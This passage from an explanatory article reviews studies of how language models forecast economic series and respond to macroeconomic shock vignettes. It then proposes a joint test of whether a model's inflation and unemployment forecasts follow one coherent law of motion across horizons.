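Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave Afrouzi's task to six language models from 2023 and 2024. They generated 100 series for each of the six values of $\rho$, showed the models the charts as images, and collected five rounds of forecasts per series. For the large models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro), perceived persistence one step ahead was close to the truth. Like people, the models that the study classes as small (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) perceived too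 much persistence, especially when true persistence was low. Telling the large models the form of the equation made them overreact more, though the same information had made no difference to the MIT students.

Gao and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-32B. They listed the 40 values as text and asked for the changes in the next two. They report the error-revision slope rather than perceived persistence. The slope was negative and highly significant in all six conditions, ranging from −0.456 when $\rho$ was 0 to −0.260 when $\rho$ was 1. Telling Qwen to be a "sophisticated rational investor" hardly changed the slopes. When the prompt included a paragraph explaining extrapolation bias and warning against it, they ranged from −0.438 to −0.150.

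They then trained Qwen further on about 30,000 examples, each pairing a series with the best possible forecast. On new series, the slopes shrank to between −0.073 and −0.003, and none was statistically significant.

They also tried this on monthly returns of large US companies. Nobody knows the best forecast for these, so the training had to use actual returns. Before training, an extra percentage point of return last month raised Qwen's forecast for next month by 0.39 points. After training, it lowered the forecast by 0.12 points. In the test period, an extra point was followed by an actual return only about 0.05 points lower, so the training probably overcorrected.

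### Why the two studies disagree

The simplest explanation is that the studies used different models. Qwen3-32B is probably much smaller than GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, and its results resemble those of the small models in the study by Bini and colleagues. The tasks also differed. Reading values off a chart differs from reading a list of numbers, and asking for changes rather than levels may push forecasts towards the latest value. A forecaster with no idea what comes next might answer "no change" when asked for a change, which amounts to a persistence of 1, but give the average of the series when asked for a level, which amounts to a persistence of 0. Gao and colleagues asked for changes to imitate the way people start from the last point on a chart.

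The two measures can also give conflicting results for the same forecasts. When $\rho$ is 0, nothing the forecaster knows helps predict the next value, so the error-revision slope depends only on how the forecasts vary. The slope is −0.5 whenever the one-step and two-step forecasts have equal variance. This is true both of a forecaster who adds tiny random errors to perfect forecasts and of one who always predicts no change. Qwen's slope of −0.456 is therefore little evidence of overreaction by itself.

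The slope moves towards zero as persistence rises, which Gao and colleagues present as a match with human behaviour. This is not very informative either, because a forecaster who ignores persistence and always predicts no change has a slope of $-(1-\rho)/2$, which also rises from −0.5 to 0 as $\rho$ goes from 0 to 1. Qwen's slope of −0.260 when $\rho$ is 1 is more informative. "No change" is the best forecast there and would give a slope of 0, so Qwen must have either extrapolated recent movements or added noise.

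Qwen's forecasts were poor, however we interpret the slopes. With $\rho$ at 0 the best forecast is always zero, but Qwen's one-step forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9, nearly as large as the series' own. Afrouzi and colleagues prefer perceived persistence as a measure partly because noise in the forecasts can push the error-revision slope below zero. Neither study of language models runs both designs on the same model, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the task or the measure.

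### Forecasts for different horizons

A forecaster with one persistence and a fixed mean must satisfy the horizon restriction from the inflation example. If $b_h$ is the slope of its $h$-step forecasts on the latest value, then $b_2$ must equal $b_1^2$ and $b_5$ must equal $b_1^5$.

The error-revision regression doesn't impose this. In these experiments, the regression uses the two-step forecast only as the starting point for the revision. If the one-step forecast is the best possible, nothing known when it was made can predict its error, so the slope is zero however bad the two-step forecast was.

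People fail the horizon restriction. Those who saw a series with a persistence of 0.6 had a one-step slope of 0.85, so under the restriction their slope should be 0.72 at two steps and 0.44 at five. Afrouzi and colleagues also collected forecasts five and ten steps ahead and converted the slope at each horizon $h$ to a persistence per period by taking its $h$th root. The further ahead people forecast, the more the persistence implied by their forecasts exceeded the true persistence.

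The large models in the study by Bini and colleagues seem to fail too. Their perceived persistence was about right at one step but significantly too high at five. The paper plots these estimates without giving their values and includes no two-step estimate, so readers can't use it to check the squared relation. The one-step and five-step estimates also come from separate experiments, but a proper test would use forecasts from the same conversation.

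A shifting estimate of the mean could explain both failures. Suppose the forecaster knows $\rho$ but sets its estimate of the long-run mean to a fraction $w$ of the latest value. The slopes are then

$$b_h = \rho^h + (1-\rho^h)\,w$$

With $\rho = 0.6$ and $w = 0.625$, they are 0.85 at one step, 0.76 at two and 0.65 at five, so they fall much more slowly than the restriction allows. Yet all the forecasts made on any one date follow from the same mean and the same persistence. The forecaster's mistake is to change its mind about the mean whenever a new value arrives, although with 40 earlier values to average, one more should barely matter. (In the full model of Afrouzi and colleagues, $w$ also depends on the horizon, and then even forecasts made on the same date conflict.)

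Taking roots can also make a small problem look large. If $\rho$ is 0.2 and $w$ is only 0.1, the one-step slope is 0.28, not far from the true 0.2. The five-step slope is 0.10, but its fifth root is 0.63, which looks like a severe error on a chart of perceived persistence. Comparing $b_5$ with $b_1^5$ directly is safer.

A tester can ask for three forecasts at once to separate a shifting mean from a real conflict between horizons. Under a single law of this form, each step towards the mean is $\rho$ times the one before. In the example with $\rho = 0.6$, a latest value of 20 leads to forecasts of 17, 15.2 and 14.12, so the steps are −3, −1.8 and −1.08. This holds whatever mean the forecasts are based on, though the ratios become unreliable when the steps are very small.

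Gao and colleagues don't report slopes by horizon either, but they do report how much the forecasts vary. The table compares the standard deviations of Qwen's forecasts with those of the best possible forecasts, which follow from the equation for the series.

| True persistence | One step: best | One step: before training | One step: after training | Two steps: best | Two steps: before training | Two steps: after training |
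|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 | 0 | 21.2 | 12.1 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 0.8 | 21.7 | 11.8 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 | 9.0 | 25.6 | 16.0 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 21.3 | 35.2 | 26.5 |

Training brought the one-step forecasts close to the best possible but left the two-step forecasts varying far too much. In every row, the two-step forecasts vary more than the one-step forecasts, both before and after training. With a persistence between 0 and 1, the two-step forecasts should vary less, because forecasts should get closer to the mean as the horizon grows. The shifting mean described above can't explain this, since it also makes the slopes fall with the horizon. When $\rho$ was 0, the trained model's two-step forecasts averaged 6.0, while its one-step forecasts averaged 0.2, close to the true mean of zero.

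The trained model therefore passes the error-revision test even though its forecasts for the two horizons don't seem to follow from one law of motion. Ambiguity in the question may partly explain this. A "change" in the value two periods ahead could mean the change from today or from one period ahead, and a model that mixed up the two would give erratic two-step forecasts. Asking for levels instead of changes removes the ambiguity.

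## Language models answering questions about economic shocks and prices

A simulated series shows how a language model extends a row of numbers, but it contains no economics. To find out whether a model expects higher oil prices to raise unemployment, a tester has to ask about both. Asking for an ordinary forecast works poorly, since the model has to guess whether oil prices are higher because of a booming world economy, which lowers unemployment, or because of trouble at oil producers, which may raise it.

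A *vignette*, a short hypothetical scenario, removes the guesswork by stating what changed and why. Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy*, used four of them to study Americans' beliefs about the economy. Lin, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, later put closely matching questions to a language model, with this wording:

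| Shock | Size | What the scenario adds |
|---|---|---|
| Oil price | $30 a barrel up or down, from $54 | The cause is a change in production technology in the Middle East |
| Government spending | Grows 2.4 points more or less than usual | The change is in defence, is temporary and leaves taxes alone |
| Interest rate | Half a point up or down, from 2.5% | The central bank's view of the economy has not changed |
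| Income tax | One point up or down, about $400 a year | The change is temporary and leaves government spending alone |

The first three scenarios also call the change unexpected, so people and firms can't have prepared for it. Respondents forecast inflation and unemployment over the next 12 months twice, first with nothing changed and then with the shock. The perceived effect is the difference:

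$$\text{effect} = \text{forecast with the shock} - \text{forecast without it}$$

Subtracting one forecast from the other removes anything that shifts both equally, such as general pessimism or a wrong idea of current unemployment. Hou and Wang had to use statistical methods to separate such influences from perceived links.

The answers still reflect more than causal beliefs. Some people explain the interest rate change as the central bank's response to the economy, although the scenario rules this out. The oil scenario also doesn't specify what the central bank does next, so people who agree about the effects of oil prices may still expect different actions from the bank.

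### Households and experts

Andre and colleagues surveyed 6,500 US households and 1,500 experts, giving them all the same information about the economy. Beliefs varied widely within both groups, even about whether a shock would raise or lower inflation and unemployment. The average household's beliefs also differed greatly from the average expert's. In an earlier version of the study, Andre and colleagues reported that the experts' predictions mostly matched the effect sizes in standard economic models and vector autoregressions.

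The disagreement seems to arise partly because people think of different mechanisms. When the interest rate rises, someone who thinks about demand will expect people to borrow and spend less, which lowers inflation. Someone who thinks about costs will expect firms to pay more for their loans and pass this on in their prices, which raises inflation. In their explanations, experts mostly mentioned costs for the oil shock and demand for the other three shocks, while many households mentioned costs or jobs for all four.

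A forecaster with a single model would weigh both costs and demand in every answer. One who uses whichever comes to mind first might think of costs in one answer and demand in the next, and those answers might be inconsistent. But the study shows disagreement between people, which doesn't establish that any one person is inconsistent.

### A language model in both roles

Lin and colleagues had Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, play 500 households and 137 experts. Each household prompt described a real respondent to the 2019 Michigan survey, including their age, income, politics, and whether they expected prices and unemployment to rise. It also included a post from the social network X and an instruction on how confidently to hold those expectations. The expert prompts combined a professional forecaster's expectations with a career profile and material from web searches. Only 47 of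 the profiles described real people, and a language model wrote the other 90. The researchers matched profiles with forecasts at random.

As with people, the simulated experts agreed with one another more than the simulated households did, and their answers were closer to textbook predictions. Most experts expected higher oil prices to raise both inflation and unemployment. The paper shows the direction and size of the responses to each shock only in charts, and mainly compares the shapes of the simulated and human distributions. The researchers sorted the answers into bins and correlated the share of simulated answers in each bin with the share of human answers. The correlation was around 0.8 in most cases and never below 0.5, although the simulated answers varied less than people's.

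These scores are weak evidence of a single model because they treat inflation and unemployment separately. If we shuffled the unemployment answers among the 500 simulated households, every score would stay the same, but any connection between a household's two answers would disappear.

Lin and colleagues also did not run an easy consistency check. Each simulated respondent answered for both a rise and a fall, whereas Andre and colleagues had assigned people to different scenarios. Under a linear law of motion, a $30 fall in the oil price should have exactly the opposite effect of a $30 rise. Like the original study, Lin and colleagues reversed the signs of the answers about falls and pooled them with the answers about rises, so their results don't show whether the two sets of answers agree.

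Some of the similarity to people came from survey data in the prompts. Removing the respondents' earlier expectations made the match considerably worse, and Qwen did worst with only basic instructions. Qwen's training data may also have included descriptions of the original study, which appeared three years before the model. Lin and colleagues reply that developers rarely train on individual survey responses and that the model did badly without the extra information. These points weaken the concern, but a published summary of how households and experts differ could have been enough to guide the role-play.

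They also turned the written explanations into cause-and-effect diagrams. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap with people's diagrams was 0.63 to 0.92 for the full prompts and 0.28 to 0.53 for the basic ones. So the model can explain its forecasts much as people do, but the explanations may not describe how it produced the forecasts.

### An inflation survey with the prices supplied

Beliefs about prices are easier to check, because overall inflation is roughly an average of inflation rates for different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) used this relationship to test GPT-3.5 in *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, a Bank of England working paper. They chose the June 2023 version because its training data ended in September 2021, before UK inflation surged.

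The researchers gave GPT-3.5 a description of a respondent to the Bank of England's Inflation Attitudes Survey, along with recent inflation rates for food, restaurants, energy and everything else. The model then had to choose an answer from the survey's list without explaining it. For the February 2023 survey, with 4,472 respondents, its average answer for inflation over the past year was 9.4%. The average among people was 8.6%, and the official figure was 9.2%.

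This result is less impressive than it looks, because the weighted average of the inflation rates in the prompt is about 9.9%, so calculating that average would have come close too. The result also depended on a high *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, which the researchers had chosen to match people's answers in the previous survey. The high temperature improved the match partly by making some simulated respondents report falling prices in the middle of the surge. The correlation between individuals' real and simulated answers was about zero.

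At a temperature of zero, which makes the answers as predictable as possible, the averages were:

| Inflation, % | Past year | Next year | Two years ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.57 | 5.07 | 3.80 | 3.94 |
| GPT-3.5 with the price figures | 10.76 | 6.26 | 5.65 | 5.36 |
| GPT-3.5 without them | 3.18 | 3.23 | 3.17 | 3.10 |
| Effect of the price figures | 7.58 | 3.03 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

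The last row gives a rough check of the horizon restriction. With a single persistence parameter and a fixed mean, the effect should shrink by the same factor every year. It falls to 40% of its initial size in the first year, so it should be about 1.2 points after two years and 0.1 after five, but it is still 2.26 points after five. A richer law of motion could produce this pattern if the energy shock fades quickly and the rest of the inflation is almost permanent. But GPT-3.5's forecasts would then imply that the Bank of England, which aims for 2%, would tolerate high inflation for years.

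### Dividing an answer among its causes

To see how GPT-3.5 used the price figures, Anesti and colleagues varied one figure at a time and held the others at their long-run averages. Over the range where its answers rose steadily, an extra point of food and restaurant inflation raised its estimate of overall inflation by 0.68 points, four times the 0.17 implied by their weight. For energy, the increase was 0.15 points, compared with the correct 0.04. For everything else, it was 0.77, close to the correct 0.79.

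If every price rises one point faster, inflation is one point higher by definition, yet these three responses add up to 1.60. A household that spends more than most on food could reasonably give food a higher weight, but no household's weights can add up to more than 1. The comparison is approximate because the researchers measured each response separately.

When several figures change at once, the effect of one may depend on the others. Suppose an answer is 0 when all inflation rates are zero, 6 with high food inflation alone, 2 with high energy inflation alone and 10 with both. Energy adds 2 if we introduce it first and 4 if we introduce it second. Its *Shapley value* is the average, 3. Food adds 6 or 8, so its Shapley value is 7. The two values sum to 10, the total change in the answer.

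With food and restaurants ($F$), energy ($E$) and everything else ($B$), there are six possible orders. Let $g$ be the average answer when the listed components have their February 2023 values and the rest are zero. The Shapley value of energy is

$$\tfrac13[g(E)-g(0)]+\tfrac16[g(F,E)-g(F)]+\tfrac16[g(E,B)-g(B)]+\tfrac13[g(F,E,B)-g(F,B)]$$

The first row of the next table multiplies each inflation rate in the prompt by its weight. The other rows are for GPT-3.5.

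| Contribution to inflation, points | Food and restaurants | Energy | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate times weight | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3.5, one figure changed at a time | 7.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5, Shapley value | 6.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The Shapley values sum to 10.7, almost all of GPT-3.5's average answer. The paper prints a total one point higher, apparently by mistake. All three rows would be the same for a forecaster that took the weighted average. GPT-3.5 attributed more than half of inflation to food, and energy affected its answer more when food inflation was also high.

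People also overreact to food prices. In a regression on past surveys, an extra point of food and restaurant inflation raised their average estimate by about 0.3 points, nearly twice its weight in the price index. Because the prompt told GPT-3.5 to pretend to be a particular person, some of its overreaction may come from accurately imitating people.

Acting doesn't easily explain two other results. GPT-3.5's answers hardly changed as inflation in "everything else" rose from 0 to 2%, but rose steadily once it passed 2%. That category makes up 79% of spending, and its inflation averaged 1.7% before the surge, so in normal conditions most of the basket had little effect on the answers. GPT-3.5 may have treated anything up to the Bank's 2% target as unremarkable, although the researchers found no apparent reason for the kink. At very high rates of food inflation, the answers also stopped rising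 consistently with food prices. The top option of "more than 15%" could explain why they levelled off, but not why they would fall. Anesti and colleagues concluded from these irregularities that GPT-3.5 "lacks a consistent model of consumer price inflation".

That verdict applies to one old model, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers couldn't just switch to newer OpenAI models, because those had presumably learned about the surge. When the researchers left out the price figures, average answers rose by about 3 points for each year later that a model was released. Six open models with early enough training data often failed to follow the instructions. But the arithmetic test can be used on models that know about 2022, because the weights must add up to 1 whatever the year. A tester could give a current model invented inflation rates and look for the same faults.

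### What changes inside a model

In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, an added network that translates a model's activity into many features. Only a few features are active at once, and each ideally stands for one concept. The researchers sorted 7,278 features into 46 economic topics.

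Following Bybee's method, researchers gave Gemma articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and asked whether each would raise or lower one of 14 economic variables. The questions differed only in the name of the variable. For one article about a bank losing a client and cutting jobs, a question about the S&P 500 share index activated features for index investing and stock markets, while a question about employment activated features for human resources.

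Chen and colleagues measured each feature's influence across all the articles by multiplying its activity by the answer's sensitivity to it. Corporate finance topics accounted for 61% of the total influence on forecasts of business investment. The largest group was macroeconomics for consumption forecasts, at 34%, and financial markets for forecasts of the interest rate on top-rated corporate bonds, at 31%.

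These differences don't imply separate models of the economy, since an economist with one coherent model would also think about hiring when asked about employment and about share prices when asked about the S&P 500. The maps for individual articles couldn't show a shared model anyway, because the researchers first subtracted the activity common to all 14 questions.

For the 2008 financial crisis, Gemma predicted that the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills would rise, while professional forecasters expected it to fall. Asked about a similar crisis, it explained that nervous investors would buy safe Treasury bills and push up "their rates". But heavy buying raises the price of the bills, which lowers their interest rate. When asked directly in another experiment, Gemma correctly answered that bond prices fall when interest rates rise, but it failed to apply this relation in its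 forecast.

When the researchers amplified a feature associated with quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to lower interest rates, Gemma predicted a fall and mentioned the central bank's response. So the network already had a relevant concept that the original question hadn't activated strongly enough, much as people answer with whichever mechanism comes to mind. But the researchers chose the feature after seeing the error, and amplifying a concept tied to lower rates could push forecasts down whether or not the reasoning improved.

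The study also gives reason to distrust models' explanations. The researchers asked Gemma how much each topic mattered to its forecasts. For four variables, including the Treasury bill rate, its answers did not correlate significantly with the topics' measured influence. The causal diagrams that Lin and colleagues drew from written explanations may have the same weakness, although Qwen3-235B is a much larger model than Gemma.

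Role-play instructions can also have side effects. Telling Gemma to be more risk-averse also changed its activity on unrelated topics. When the instruction was strong enough, Gemma chose a project worth $7 million over an equally risky one worth $12 million. A persona in a vignette study may change more than the researcher intends.

### Relations built into a simulation

Researchers also look for textbook relations in whole simulated economies. In *EconAgent* (2023), language models play households, which differ in age and job and decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. The simulation produced a correlation of −0.918 between growth and changes in unemployment, which looks like Okun's law, the relation economists also look for in human forecasts.

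Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, rebuilt the simulated economy and found that the language models had little to do with it. The program calculates output almost directly from the number of people working. If each of $L$ workers out of $N$ people produces $k$ units, then

$$Y = kL, \qquad U = 1-\frac{L}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta U = -\frac{\Delta Y}{kN}$$

Unemployment must fall whenever output rises, regardless of how the households make their work decisions. When Itkin replaced those decisions with coin flips, the correlation was −0.998, even closer to a perfect Okun's law than when language models made them.

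Wages in the simulation depend on shortages and surpluses of goods, and employment does not affect them directly, so the Phillips curve is not built in this way. The published correlation of −0.619 between unemployment and inflation must therefore come partly from the households' behaviour. Itkin collected decisions from a DeepSeek model, fitted a simple formula to them and used it to run the economy. The correlation was −0.43 when DeepSeek answered immediately and −0.73 when it reasoned first. With more dramatic wording about inflation, the correlations were 0.04 and −0.66.

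This Phillips curve appears when the households work more as prices rise. A household can follow that rule without any view of how unemployment affects inflation, so even this curve isn't evidence that the households understand the economy. Its strength also depends on the number of households simulated. In one version, the correlation went from −0.34 with 20 households to −0.61 with 500, although the households followed the same rule in both cases.

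## A joint test designed for language models

Researchers have used simulated series to test whether forecasts for different horizons agree, but only with one variable at a time. Vignettes cover inflation and unemployment together, but usually at a single horizon. A test for one law of motion across the economy needs at least two variables and two horizons. Nobody seems to have published such a test of a language model, so the procedure below is a proposal, built mostly from existing parts.

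Bini and colleagues came close to a joint test. They regressed forecasts $s$ periods ahead on the latest value and wrote the coefficient as $\hat\rho^s$, as the horizon restriction requires. But they estimated a separate $\hat\rho$ for each horizon and did not test whether a single value fits all horizons. In *Bridging Expectation Signals* (2026), a language model playing a household or a chief executive received two pieces of news at once in each of 720 trials, and the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave each piece. Each persona forecast only one quantity, its own income or profit growth, so there was no second variable to compare.

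### What changes when the forecaster is a language model

Hou and Wang had to work backwards from forecast errors because they couldn't observe what news each household had received. A prompt can state current inflation and unemployment exactly. In Hou and Wang's updating rule, the news is then the state itself ($s_t = x_t$ and $G = I$), and a forecaster who trusts the figures gives them full weight ($K = I$). The old forecast drops out, which leaves

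$$f_{t+1} = \hat{A}x_t$$

The tester knows $x_t$ and records $f_{t+1}$, so an ordinary regression gives $\hat{A}$. The original joint-learning test would be useless here. The new information removes all earlier errors, so the test's coefficients, $\hat{A}(I-KG)$, would all be zero however strongly the model linked inflation to unemployment.

Language models also make it easier to collect enough data. Hou and Wang had 152 quarters of average forecasts for one horizon, and had to convert answers of "more" and "less" into numbers. A tester can ask a language model for numbers at any horizon, from hundreds of starting points, and repeat each question in a new session with no memory of the last. Andrews points out that full tests of rationality need so many questions that they are hard to run on people, whereas questions for a language model are easy to write and the answers are easy to collect.

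### Collecting the forecasts

The procedure has five steps:

1. Simulate several hundred histories of inflation and unemployment, each 40 quarters long, all from the same law of motion.
2. Put each history in a prompt as data for an unnamed country, with the quarters numbered instead of dated.
3. In a fresh session, with search and memory switched off, ask for the average forecast of one variable at one horizon.
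4. Do the same for the other variable and the other horizons, and repeat the whole set several times.
5. For each horizon, regress the forecasts on the last quarter's inflation and unemployment.

All the histories should come from one law because a sensible forecaster learns from the data it sees. If inflation is persistent in one history and short-lived in another, the forecaster would reasonably use a different $\hat{A}$ for each. The question should ask for levels, which are less ambiguous than changes, and for the average over possible outcomes, because the restrictions below may not hold for medians or most likely values.

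When the series are labelled "inflation" and "unemployment", the model's answers reflect both the figures and what it has learned about economics. Running the same histories again as "series A" and "series B" would show how much the labels matter. If high values of the first series raise the model's forecasts of the second only when the series have economic names, the link probably comes from its training.

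A simple vector autoregression is the best source of histories for the main test, because the last values of each history contain everything needed to forecast. Richer simulators are available for later checks. In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, Chib, Tan and Zhang (2026) estimated a standard 46-equation model of the US economy and used it to generate 10,000 histories of 1,000 quarters each, including occasional crises, to train a small transformer. Each history has its own parameter values, and two variables reveal only part of the economy's state, so a coherent forecaster could easily fail a simple test on these histories.

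The cost is modest. With 400 histories, two variables, three horizons and five repeats, the test needs 12,000 sessions. Potash paid about \$4 for 1,590 prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and about \$70 for the same number to Grok 4.7. At those rates, 12,000 sessions would cost roughly \$30 with GPT-6.1 Sol and \$530 with Grok 4.7.

### The horizon restriction with two variables

Let $x_j$ be the last quarter's inflation and unemployment in history $j$, and let $f_{h,j}$ be the two forecasts for $h$ quarters later. The regressions are

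$$f_{h,j} = c_h + M_h x_j + \text{error}$$

$M_h$ is a matrix of four slopes and $c_h$ holds two intercepts. A forecaster with one law of motion $\hat{A}$ and one pair of long-run averages $\mu$ has $M_h = \hat{A}^h$ and $c_h = (I-\hat{A}^h)\mu$. Therefore

$$M_2 = M_1^2, \qquad c_2 = (I+M_1)\,c_1$$

One horizon can't reveal a contradiction, because its six coefficients are just enough to estimate the six numbers in $\hat{A}$ and $\mu$. Each additional horizon adds six coefficients but no new unknowns, so it adds six restrictions, four on the slopes and two on the intercepts.

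Take the law of motion with invented numbers from earlier, in which inflation raises unemployment in the next period:

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0\\0.1&0.7\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_1^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&0\\0.15&0.49\end{pmatrix}$$

The 0.15 is the effect of an extra point of inflation on unemployment two quarters later. Unemployment rises by 0.1 in the first quarter, and 70% of that rise remains in the second, which contributes 0.07. The other 0.08 comes from the 80% of the extra inflation that lasts into the first quarter and raises unemployment in the second.

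If inflation averages 2% and unemployment averages 5%, the intercepts for inflation and unemployment must be 0.4 and 1.3 in the one-quarter-ahead forecasts, and 0.72 and 2.25 in the two-quarter-ahead forecasts. If inflation starts at 4% and unemployment at 5%, the forecasts are 3.6% inflation and 5.2% unemployment for the next quarter, and 3.28% and 5.3% for the quarter after that.

Now suppose a language model's one-quarter forecasts follow $M_1$, but its two-quarter forecasts ignore the link between the variables:

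$$M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&0\\0&0.49\end{pmatrix}$$

Testing one variable at a time would reveal no error, because 0.64 is the square of 0.8 and 0.49 is the square of 0.7. The joint test gives 0 where the value should be 0.15.

Estimates vary by chance, so the tester needs a way to judge all six gaps at once. Let $g$ be the list of gaps, $V$ the estimated variances and covariances of the twelve coefficients, and $J$ the matrix showing how much each gap changes when each coefficient changes slightly. The *Wald statistic* is

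$$W = g'\,(J V J')^{-1} g$$

For a single gap, $W$ is the square of the ratio of the gap to its standard error. If the missing 0.15 has a standard error of 0.03, that gap alone gives a value of 25. With six restrictions, a coherent forecaster would produce a $W$ above 12.6 about 5% of the time. With three horizons there are twelve restrictions, and the cutoff is 21.0. The formula uses a linear approximation for the effect of small errors on a squared term. Paleka and colleagues use the same approximation to decide how much noise to allow when a check multiplies probabilities.

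$V$ should group, or *cluster*, the errors by history, because a history's peculiarities, such as a run of high inflation ten quarters ago, affect all 30 answers about it. Treating the 12,000 answers as independent would make the standard errors too small, since the answers come from only 400 histories.

Computer scientists use a similar restriction to design networks that predict a compressed summary of future data. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) builds the network around one matrix whose powers give predictions for every horizon, and suggests fitting a separate matrix for each horizon to check whether the single matrix is adequate. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) extends the comparison to whole probability distributions and trains a network to bring its direct prediction for a later date closer to the result of applying its one-step prediction repeatedly. Both methods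 use the network's predicted distributions, whereas someone testing a commercial language model may have only its answers.

### Today's forecast and tomorrow's

The rule of *iterated expectations* requires a forecaster's forecast today to equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make tomorrow. If it expects to raise its inflation forecast next quarter, it should raise it now. This holds for any coherent forecaster, whether or not its law of motion is linear.

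Suppose inflation is 4%, and a language model gives a 60% chance that it will be 3% next quarter and a 40% chance that it will be 6%. In separate sessions, the tester adds each of these values to the history as if it had happened and asks about the following quarter. The model forecasts 2.5% after the 3% and 6.5% after the 6%, perhaps because it expects inflation to feed on itself once it is high. Its forecast today for two quarters ahead must then be

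$$0.6 \times 2.5 + 0.4 \times 6.5 = 4.1$$

In the full test, each possible next quarter must also include a value for unemployment, because the later sessions show both variables. If the law of motion is linear, this calculation reduces to $M_2 = M_1^2$.

The hard part is measuring the model's expectations for next quarter. The tester can ask for a list of scenarios with probabilities, although a short list only approximates a full distribution. Estimating uncertainty from the spread of answers to a repeated question works badly if the model nearly always gives its best guess.

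A version that requires less computation samples a few possible next quarters from the model's own distribution for each history and records how each one changes the forecast. Over many histories, these revisions should average zero, and nothing in the original prompt should predict them. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this idea to language models' reasoning by regressing changes in stated beliefs on the initial beliefs. If beliefs that start high tend to rise further, the initial beliefs fail to reflect a predictable change. In the economic version, a model whose forecasts consistently follow a false law still passes, because the next quarter's values come from the model's own distribution instead of from real outcomes.

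Random noise can distort this regression. If an initial forecast is too high by chance, the next one will usually be lower, which looks like a predictable revision. To avoid this, the tester can measure the revision in one run and use the forecast from a separate run of the same question as the predictor.

Earlier studies of language models tested a related rule by having models continue their own output. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) sampled many continuations of a series and compared their statistics with the range produced by a forecaster known to follow the rule. Researchers testing economic forecasts could make a similar comparison by running a simulated coherent forecaster through the same procedure as the language model, which would show how large the gaps can be from sampling alone.

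In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one session. Its earlier answers gave it no new information about which option was right, so its average probabilities should have stayed the same. They drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Putting five answers from ordinary sessions in the prompt greatly reduced the drift. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for the rule to hold but don't prove that it does. The economic test is more demanding because each quarter brings new information and the forecast has to move by the right amount.

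### Averaging over causes

High inflation can come from a supply problem, such as a fuel shortage, or from strong demand. A forecaster might expect unemployment to rise in one case and fall in the other. By the same logic as the expected evidence check, its overall unemployment forecast must be the average of its forecasts for the two cases, weighted by how likely it thinks each cause is.

Suppose a language model judges supply and demand equally likely to be behind a burst of inflation. In separate sessions, it forecasts that unemployment will rise by 0.6 points if the cause is supply and fall by 0.4 points if the cause is demand. When the prompt doesn't give the cause, its forecast must be

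$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times (-0.4) = +0.1$$

A direct answer of −0.2 would seem reasonable to anyone who had learned the Phillips curve, but it would differ by 0.3 points from the value the other answers imply. Like iterated expectations, this test does not need a linear law, but it does need a complete list of causes that don't overlap. The tester should therefore either include "both" and "neither" in the list or describe an economy in which exactly one of the two causes operates.

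Potash's test of hidden facts has the same structure, with probabilities in place of unemployment forecasts, and two details of its design are worth copying. The prompt states that the model has learned the hidden fact "from a completely reliable check", which prevents the model from discounting it. Potash also used only items for which the hidden fact makes a real difference to the answer. If the model forecast a 0.1 rise in unemployment whatever the cause, any weights would give 0.1, and the model could hardly fail the test.

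Those results suggest that economic questions will be difficult. When the prompt stated every probability in the simpler synthetic items, no model's average gap exceeded about 1.4 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. When it used words such as "usually" and the answer depended on several linked claims, the average gap was equivalent to about 16 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 20 for Claude Haiku 5.5. An economic forecaster has to supply the probabilities itself, as in these harder items. A gap also doesn't show which answer is wrong. When the two answers conflicted, Gemini's direct answer was usually further from the truth than its average over causes, while Haiku's was usually closer.

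### Why forecasts alone can't reveal causes

The overall forecast of +0.1 fits many different beliefs. One forecaster might expect unemployment to rise by 0.1 whatever the cause. Another might see a 30% chance that the cause is supply, which would raise unemployment by 0.8, and a 70% chance that it is demand, which would lower it by 0.2. Their forecasts differ only once they learn the cause.

More forecasts of the same kind don't help. Suppose the tester has estimated $M_1$ and also knows how uncertain the model is. Surprises in inflation and unemployment each have a standard deviation of 1 point, and their correlation is 0.5. Two causal accounts fit all of this:

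$$B_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0.87\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.87&0.5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The left column of each matrix shows how an independent inflation shock changes inflation and unemployment in the quarter when it arrives, and the right column does the same for an unemployment shock. In $B_1$, inflation shocks immediately raise unemployment, but unemployment shocks don't immediately change inflation. In $B_2$ it is the other way round. Both matrices imply the same variances and correlation, which is possible because these three numbers can't determine a matrix's four entries. Both also give the same average forecasts, since the shocks average zero.

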